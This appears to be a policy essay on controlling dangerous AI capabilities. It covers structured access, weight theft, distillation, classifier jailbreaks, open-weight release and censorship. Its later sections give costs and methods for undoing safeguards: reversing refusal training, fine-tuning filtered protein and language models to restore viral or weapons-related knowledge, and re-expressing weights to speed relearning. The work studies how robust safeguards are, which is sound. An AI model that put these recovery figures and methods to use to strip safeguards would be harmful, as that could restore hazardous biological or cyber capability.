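| How long Anthropic keeps data | 30 days for all traffic | Eligible customers can use Fable with no retention | 30 days by default for Mythos, with exceptions |

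The safeguards have become more precise. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. This was partly because Anthropic now let the public model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The company also announced a system that stores monitoring data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, where the customer does any human review by default.

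Anthropic has also expanded vetting. In October it opened three tiers for security professionals, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and a separate programme serves the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the newest pair still share one underlying model.

This arrangement does well on the second of the four tests, which is whether the model stays useful. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public model scores 74.6% on a test of scientific computing and Mythos scores 75.3%. The company attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap was larger on a programming test of version 5.1, where the public model, Fable, scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. These averages don't show the larger losses for the users most affected, such as a virologist outside the verification programme.

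The weaker models are also becoming more dangerous. On a test of how well models rediscover known software flaws, Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scores 81.3%, higher than the 78.3% scored by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users. Sending a risky request to a weaker model is safe only while that model can't do much harm or has its own safeguards. Anthropic now blocks most cybersecurity work on the public version of Opus 5.5 too.

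OpenAI has done something similar. In August it gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and expanded Daybreak, its programme for supplying them with models and tools. Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

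OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. OpenAI then released Astra to Daybreak organisations and, soon afterwards, to paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this model as more capable at security research and trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

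### How custody leaks

Theft of the weights would do the most damage, because a thief could run the model without the provider's classifiers, identity checks and logs. Shevlane therefore counted strong cybersecurity among the controls that structured access needs. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, someone who stole the public version's weights would also have the restricted one. The thief might still have to undo some refusal training, but that takes little fine-tuning.

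OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These precautions show that the company takes theft seriously, but not how well they would withstand a capable intelligence service.

An intruder can also use a restricted model without taking its weights. VKTR, a technology news site, wrote that an unauthorised group had reportedly accessed Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch. This is less serious than theft of the weights, because a provider that notices the intruder can shut off access.

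Distillation is slower than stealing the weights and gives a less exact copy, but a rival can do it through the ordinary service. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, and that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's *Security* news page also lists a 30 September announcement about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

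Classifiers should keep many of the most hazardous answers out of the copy. But rivals can still give the copy general skill in programming or science, and can then train it on any data they choose. Anthropic worries that such copies would spread nearly the best available capabilities without adequate safeguards.

Shevlane suggested limiting the number of requests each user could make, but this works poorly against someone with thousands of accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed how new accounts could use its API, to close a publicly documented way of extracting the model's reasoning. These measures make distillation harder, but a provider can't stop it altogether while selling useful answers to the public. The companies' announcements cover only the campaigns they detected.

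Some misuse will also get past the classifiers. Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days of the launch, though Anthropic, governments and outside firms had already done thousands of hours of testing. But the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreak by the end of June. In September it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. This is a far better record than tamper-resistant weights have, since most of those lost their protection after a few steps of fine-tuning. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic commissioned or ran most of the tests, and someone with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

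The June episode also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

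A provider can repair its safeguards after a narrow jailbreak or a stolen login, but it can't retrieve stolen weights or a model that a rival has already distilled. Keeping the weights therefore protects best against individuals who misuse the model, and less well against states and companies with the resources to make or steal a copy.

### Depending on the custodian

The political objection is that structured access makes everyone else depend on whoever holds the weights. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that Anthropic turned down could be competing against rivals with much better tools. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the models they restrict, so they have a commercial interest in these decisions.

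A custodian can also make its service worse without telling the customer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out a passage in Anthropic's launch documents about limiting some AI-development work on Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards, unlike those for biology or cybersecurity, would "not be visible to the user". It expected them to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the provider interfered.

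Monitoring creates another kind of dependence. A provider has to examine what people do in order to look for misuse. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, advice to businesses from the consultancy Forrester, warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely related.

Countries face a larger version of the problem. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the June order also covered citizens of allied nations. A hospital in Canada or a bank in Germany could have lost the model overnight, with no say in the matter, because of a security concern that the US government had not explained. Anthropic still coordinates with the US government on which foreign partners may use Mythos.

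Shevlane anticipated part of this objection and replied that structured access doesn't have to leave the decisions to companies. Governments or independent bodies could set rules for which AI capabilities a provider must offer or refuse, just as governments already tell shops not to sell alcohol to children. He also distinguished the freedom to use a technology from power over how others use it. Publishing a model gives everyone that freedom but leaves no one able to enforce shared rules.

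He also doubted that open access would make society more equal. If handcuffs became widely available, he argued, the police would still benefit most, because only they have the legal authority to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss. The argument is persuasive for surveillance, but less so for general-purpose models, which a small clinic or a poor country's civil service could use directly.

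Regulating the custodian is a good answer for citizens of the country that regulates it. Anthropic wants the US government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the June order did not meet that standard. Such a process would make sudden withdrawals less likely, and foreigners could read the rules, but they would have no vote on them.

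The companies have addressed some of the other complaints by improving the service. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's customers can store their own monitoring data once the new system reaches them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers and others secure open-source software, many of whom might not be able to pay for the best models.

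These changes reduce the everyday drawbacks of dependence, but the provider and its government can still withdraw the model. That power also makes custody safe, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours and bring it back with a new classifier. A country that wants guaranteed access would need either a share in the custody, as nations would have had through the Atomic Development Authority, or its own copy of a capable model.

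## The case for open release and stronger defences instead

A government that doesn't want to depend on Anthropic or OpenAI can download an open-weight model today. Many researchers want to keep it that way, and think making AI capability harmless before it spreads is the wrong aim. They would let capable models circulate and work on protecting whatever an attacker would target or need, such as software, public health and the companies that make DNA to order. They disagree about how much delaying that spread is worth, and some of their arguments could hold even if others fail.

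### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Controls on nuclear material work because someone can withhold it. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) compares these controls to an export cartel, which needs something only its members can supply. It argues that AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, since a few firms dominate the supply. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to China, and better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer chips.

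Kahn and Horowitz add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Like other critics of the comparison, they stress that AI is a general-purpose technology. They would govern it through bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries already have.

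Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, but no "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. The system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Klyman and Piliero overstate the nuclear distinction, since making ordinary reactor fuel already takes about 70% of the work needed to make bomb-grade uranium. They may be too pessimistic about AI, because researchers have filtered whole subjects out of small models with little loss elsewhere. Still, nobody has found an additive that makes a model useless for weapons as reliably as uranium-238 does for uranium.

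In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner raises a different objection. She observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would catch fewer of the dangerous ones. Enrichment did become cheaper after 1946, but this took decades and mainly benefited states that could build centrifuges.

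Toner's argument is the most damaging to denaturing, because a safeguard on one model does not restrict the next developer's model. The argument is stronger the sooner that next model arrives. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

### What open weights are good for

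*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the benefits of open release in detail. Some of these researchers worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

One benefit of open release is political, because people who hold the weights can change the rules on what a model may say, whereas the developer of a closed model sets those rules alone for everyone. Open release also helps science. Companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Safety filters also hinder some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including their toxic speech. Open weights may also make society less fragile. If thousands of products run on one model, they share its flaws, much as computers worldwide shared the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in Intel and ARM chips.

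Kapoor and colleagues qualify most of these claims. Researchers who want to know where a model's biases came from need its training data, which developers often keep private. Open developers usually can't see how people use their models, so they have less to learn from. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration in the chip market.

These benefits count more heavily against structured access than against denaturing, because people can still download a filtered model, study it, and run it on private data. A tamper-resistant safeguard would remove more of the benefits than filtering does, because it is meant to stop users from changing the developer's rules. But a filtered model without virology knowledge is of little use to a vaccine laboratory in a country that can't train its own model.

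### How much danger one release adds

Kapoor and colleagues argue that harm should be measured by marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines or older tools. To estimate it, an analyst has to specify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, give evidence of what open models add, say how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against these six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those studies may have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

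They worked through two examples in early 2024 and judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders had better access to their own systems. But they judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and pass the tuned model on to people with no skill, and many such models run on a phone or a laptop.

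The first of these judgements is no longer reliable, because it assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus reported that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders found many of these flaws themselves, and finding a flaw isn't the same as using it in an attack, but the increase is enough to put the old assumption in doubt.

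Marginal risk is also an imperfect rule for release because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If every developer compares its model with the last one published, the baseline rises each time. Kapoor and colleagues never offered their framework as a complete rule, and they acknowledge that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

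### Which harms have a defence downstream

Cybersecurity is the best case for strengthening defences instead of withholding technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and releasing fixes faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and people came to use them mainly for defence.

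The response to Claude Mythos Preview fits this pattern. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used their private access to find and fix flaws before anyone could exploit them, and that a few weeks' head start may have been enough. But Mozilla has engineers who can do this work, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

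Defence is harder in biology. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use an AI model, which is a strong point in their favour. But an attacker could look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Leicht and Phillips-Robins stress that later defences, such as vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance, take a long time to build, and they consider complete resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

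Defences against abusive images mostly come after the victim has been harmed, when platforms can take the images down and police can pursue the people who made them. This harm is also well documented. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues think it is feasible to crack down on specially tailored models, but too late to stop the spread of the general models they are built on.

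There is little evidence on how well any of these defences would work against AI-assisted attacks. Bengio and colleagues found few evaluations and little funding. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting society total up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes AI resilience.

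### Using the time before a capability spreads

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the argument for preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They proposed complementing such limits with adaptation, meaning any measure that reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

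Toner argued that the best closed models show what everyone will be able to do later. She called the time before widely available models catch up an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to build defensive tools with the newest models, improve disease monitoring, store protective equipment and help power companies rework their security. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

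She supports keeping frontier models private at first and publishing equivalents months or years later, because that lengthens the buffer. But she objects to a permanent ban on access, which she expects to be invasive and ineffective. Her position is closer to the 1946 committee's than her title suggests. By her reasoning, an AI denaturant that lasted a year could be useful.

The plan does require someone to delay the release of the most capable models. If developers published them immediately, attackers would get them on the same day as defenders. Toner also admits that the buffer could be too short, that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and that several threats could arrive together. She doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

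Governments may waste the time they get. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government does badly, whereas a single order can restrict a few companies. In May 2026 they warned that attempts to stop the spread of AI would become steadily more demanding, and pointed to the old US controls on encryption software, which courts and later administrations rolled back. The next month, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear a similar order against open models if officials have no tests or defences ready when a dangerous one appears. Lopez Conte (2026) finds in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models to malicious groups.

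### The censorship objection

A method that removes one kind of knowledge from a model can also remove another. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that governments and AI companies can use safety techniques to suppress facts or promote their own opinions, and that some already do. They compare the three stages at which a developer can control a model.

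| | Filtering pretraining data | Training after pretraining | Controls during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining process | The weights | The running service |
| Computing needed | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

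They give examples of all three. Chinese companies filter politically unwelcome text out of their training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists using the Chinese model Yi-large watched it replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. The problem extends beyond governments, since Elon Musk's company apparently changed the hidden instructions for its model Grok to suit his political views.

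Controls during use don't carry over to open weights, so the other two columns matter more there. Users can currently train a censored open model to discuss a forbidden subject, but a tamper-resistant safeguard that worked would stop them. Filtering keeps a model from learning about the subject in the first place, and may be harder to notice. Users can tell from a refusal that someone has set a rule, but a model that never learned about a massacre may just give a poor answer. The medical models that Rathi and Radford filtered gave confident but wrong answers.

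Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because they think it prevents serious harm. They want competing models, independent audits and standard tests for suppressed information. They also consider the reply that censors have other means, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. That reply is somewhat persuasive, since Chinese companies were filtering political text without any help from research on biological weapons. The objection is therefore a good reason for developers to publish what they filter out, but not to give up filtering.

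### Opening in stages

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of openness that depend on a model's demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely available. For riskier ones, developers could let only approved researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to sensitive data. Alternatively, people could experiment with a model in a controlled environment without receiving its weights. They conclude that if a developer can't release a model safely, it "must not be released at all".

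Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open GLM models, has since adopted a version of this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release and a red zone for suspension. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, other users then got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights last.

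Staged release gives defenders time and lets the developer stop at any point before the final step. After the final step, hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers but not determined ones. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only defences outside the model remain. Relying on those defences is tolerable if engineers can patch the danger in weeks, but much less so if protection requires years of vaccine work.

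The middle tiers are also fragile. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, as evidence that a developer can't easily enforce limits on who gets the weights. And developers don't share a standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that in May 2025 Anthropic warned of potentially high weapons risks from Claude Opus 4, a closed model, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks.

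Tse and colleagues set their threshold by comparing the danger a model creates with what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. But published weights reach every country at once. Even if a country with fast software patching and good disease surveillance could cope with a model, releasing it there would also release it in countries that have neither.

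## What it costs to undo a safeguard in open weights

Published weights would endanger badly defended countries less if the safeguards took years to undo. A safeguard passes the first of the four tests only if undoing it is slow, costly and visible. Refusal training fails this test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that Lermen and others undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200 of computing. Kuo and colleagues found that simple attacks without fine-tuning also worked on models of several sizes. Pretraining data filtering has held up best so far, so the cost of undoing it matters most.

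### The price in protein models

The clearest figures come from biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports how much work it took to restore a model's knowledge of viruses after viral data had been filtered out of its training. The team includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

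A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model trains on millions of these chains, learning to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will change a protein, but the same estimates could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights and rely on filtering the training data for safety. Evo 2, for instance, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals.

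Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million sequences. They tried four filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did.

| What the filter removed | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|
| All viral proteins, and close relatives in other organisms | 4.8% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
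| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |

At 3 billion parameters they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data removed most of the improvement that came from making the model larger on those proteins, with little effect on others. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 in the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 in the filtered one. On all other proteins, both models gained about 0.23.

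But the damage was uneven across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's decline in performance at predicting hidden amino acids. They were also the only family where the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral sequences, and counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows what recovery took for the broadest filter, measured on a group of bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses. Most figures are ranges because they scored the models only at intervals. A token here is roughly one amino acid, and the prices assume $4 an hour for an H100 AI chip.

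| Parameters | Millions of viral tokens | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 131 | under 2 minutes | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 262–393 | 14–22 minutes | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 918–1,049 | 3.4–3.8 hours | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 786–1,311 | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |

This was the most expensive case. Restoring the largest model's mutation predictions cost about $16 to $23 at the same rates. At 650 million parameters, undoing the safeguard for viruses on official biosecurity control lists took about a third as much computing as for the group in the table.

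Even data that the filter allowed brought some of the ability back. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The unfiltered model gained more from the same data, so it stayed ahead. But a biologist adapting the filtered model for harmless work could undo part of the safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not have this effect on the filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

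The study is limited because the researchers pretrained each model once, used a single design, and measured skill at prediction, which nobody yet knows how to convert into a risk of harm. They also left out the cost of finding the sequences, because most are in public databases.

### The arithmetic for a language model

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They put it at less than $100. Anyone can check this with a standard approximation for the computing that training requires:

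operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The two stages therefore come to

pretraining: 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

fine-tuning: 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

Pretraining took about 1,800 times as much computing as the longest attempt to undo the filtering. The model is the same size in both lines, so this ratio depends only on the number of tokens.

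An H100 running at 34% of its advertised speed, the rate that Maiwald and colleagues assume, performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, pretraining would take about 19,000 chip-hours and cost about $75,000, while the fine-tuning would take about 10 hours and cost $42. Maiwald and colleagues reached nearly the same result from the reported running time, estimating 10 hours on an H200, a newer chip, at $5 an hour. They assumed that the 17 hours on two chips reported by O'Brien and colleagues covered all four fine-tuning runs. If each run took 17 hours on two chips, one run would cost $170.

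Another reason the estimate may be too low is that $50 is the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried, and they reported that their filtered models resisted it. A full recovery could cost more, but an attacker could train for twenty times as long and still spend only about $1,000.

Maiwald and colleagues give two caveats of their own. The first is that their figure assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made set of papers. They note that its creators spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, and they suggest that good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. The $200,000 also paid for quiz questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, but the papers cover only a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and hazardous text may be much harder to collect. If these guesses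 are right, the data would cost hundreds of times more than the computing.

Some people also don't know how to fine-tune a language model, but this is a weaker barrier because fine-tuning is routine commercial work that many people can be hired to do.

### Hours and years

In a statement released by the State Department (1946), scientists estimated that removing a denaturant would take one to three years. One year is almost 900 times as long as ten hours of fine-tuning, and three years is about 2,600 times as long. An attacker with several chips could finish the fine-tuning sooner.

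Enriching uranium from 20% to weapon-grade takes about a tenth of the total separative work, while the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took less than a thousandth as much work as pretraining.

The owner of a restored model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon, and acquiring these could take months or years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* included steps of this kind in its estimate of two or three years. But these obstacles would exist even without the safeguard, so filtering adds only the hours of computing and the time the attacker needs to assemble the data.

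The scientists' estimate of one to three years also assumed that the separation plant had yet to be built. The AI equivalent of that plant is chips that already exist and that anyone can rent by the hour. The 1946 committee expected the diversion of reactor fuel to be conspicuous. Removing a model's safeguard would not be, because a company renting out chips would find it hard to tell that job from any other customer's fine-tuning.

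### Why ignorance doesn't guarantee slow learning

Engineers can calculate the minimum separative work needed to separate uranium isotopes, whatever machines they use. An experiment with a language model shows only how much fine-tuning one attack needed, and a better attack might need less.

A developer would like a certificate, a guarantee calculated from the published model that relearning will take at least a certain number of steps. Such a certificate could be based on mutual information, which measures how much information one thing contains about another. If a developer filters every hazardous document out of the training data, the weights contain no information about those particular documents, so the mutual information is zero. One might expect a model without that information to take a long time to learn it.

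Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that this doesn't follow. An analogy is two spreadsheets that show the same accounts. In one, every formula takes the tax rate from a single cell, while the other has the rate typed into 500 separate formulas. When the tax rate changes, the first spreadsheet needs one correction and the second needs 500.

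Neural networks have the same property. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers to every question, and some of them are much quicker to retrain than others. Someone who has the weights can convert one version into another cheaply, with no further data or training. The mutual information is the same for every version, so a certificate based on it must be low enough to hold for the quickest:

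certified steps ≤ the fewest steps that any equivalent version needs

Rosati and colleagues then show how small that number can be. Suppose x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model predicts a × x, where a is its only adjustable weight. The developer releases it with a = 0. It now answers 0 every time, which reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is

error = ½ × (a − 1)²

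At a = 0 the slope of this curve is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and the error disappears. The released model contained no information about the answer, yet it was one step away from perfect performance. A certificate based on mutual information alone therefore can't guarantee that undoing the safeguard takes more than one training step.

Real models are far more complex than this, but they can also lack knowledge of a subject and still be able to learn it quickly. In one of the team's experiments, a small language model with general pretraining learned to sort two kinds of news story in about 75 training steps. A copy that started from random weights still hadn't learned the task after 1,000 steps. A large model with a strong base of ordinary biology might learn a missing branch of it similarly quickly.

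Rosati and colleagues also tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They made re-expressed versions of the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter, each giving the same answers as the original, and fine-tuned all four models on questions from WMDP-Bio.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions used for training | Accuracy on 100 other questions | Typical number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions |
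|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, re-expressed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, re-expressed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Re-expressing the filtered model removed its advantage on the training questions and more than half of it on the other questions. Re-expressing the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous papers.

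These results come from three runs of each version. Each run went through about 1,170 questions once, in 293 steps, while the original experiment used up to 10,000 steps. With only 100 questions held back, a difference of a few points means little. The team's formula for how re-expression changes learning is exact only for the simplest training algorithm.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after allowing for re-expression. Their runs don't establish this. They sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one but didn't report speeding up the unfiltered model, which might have restored its lead. An attacker would use the quickest version of whichever model they had, so the fair comparison is between the quickest version of each.

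The experiment shows that a model's measured resistance depends partly on how the developer happened to represent the model. A developer could therefore make a model look misleadingly tamper-resistant with a change that an attacker could reverse with almost no effort. The mathematical result is more certain than the experimental one. It limits what anyone can guarantee from missing information alone, though Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still slow some attacks.

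### Larger models

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of undoing filtering could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, because it rose with each increase in model size in their experiment. This possibility is the best hope for filtering as a denaturant, since all the models tested so far are small.

Part of the rise in cost comes from the extra computing that a larger model uses for each token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much as the 650-million-parameter one. Multiplying the smaller model's cost by 4.1 gives $56 to $62, well inside the range of $47 to $79 measured for the larger model, so the larger model may have needed no more data. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, however, the number of tokens needed rose by a factor of two to four. The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn faster, and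 they did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind.

Results from text models are mixed. In tests by Glarou and Jaggi, larger models needed more tokens to recover when trained with DETER, their method of training against the subject, but not with document filtering alone. Even with DETER, the fine-tuning that undid the safeguard in their largest model would take about 40 seconds on one H100 and cost four cents. Relearning a whole subject may cost more.

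Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same half a million tokens and found that larger filtered models recovered less, across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but one pass through so little text costs about five cents even for the largest model. Roland and colleagues expect filtered models to recover at least partly if an attacker uses much more data or computing power.

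Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with model size. The results differ partly because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning became a smaller share, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained all of theirs on the same 315 billion tokens.

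The difference matters a great deal at the scale of current models. Mistral Large 4, with a trillion parameters, is about 145 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. If 305 million tokens were enough for a filtered model of that size, the formula puts the cost at about $6,000. If the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to the parameters, the cost would be nearly $900,000 and the attacker would need 44 billion tokens, or about seven million papers. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce both costs. An individual could afford the lower cost, and a government could easily afford the higher one but might not find 44 billion tokens of text on a narrow subject.

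### The missing measurements

A test at frontier scale would narrow this range. A developer would need to have two large models that differ only in their training data and let outsiders try to restore the subject missing from one of them, with budgets from $100 to perhaps $1 million. Pretraining a second frontier model would be very expensive. Modular pretraining could produce a similar pair from a single run, because the developer can keep one copy with the subject's module and delete the module from another. Roland and colleagues haven't verified that the method works at frontier scale.

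More tests would not rule out a cheaper attack. That requires a certificate, and the work of Rosati and colleagues indicates that it would have to guarantee a limit on how much progress an attacker can make throughout fine-tuning, for every permitted method and every equivalent version of the weights. Nobody has such a certificate for a large language model, so developers are left with the more modest rating that Qi and colleagues proposed, which lists the attacks a safeguard resists.

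Data and expertise may account for most of the time and money needed to undo a safeguard, so they need to be measured too. Nearly every experiment starts with a clean collection of relevant text. A more realistic experiment would give a team a harmless but obscure subject without supplying the text, then record how much time and money the team spends before the model becomes useful.

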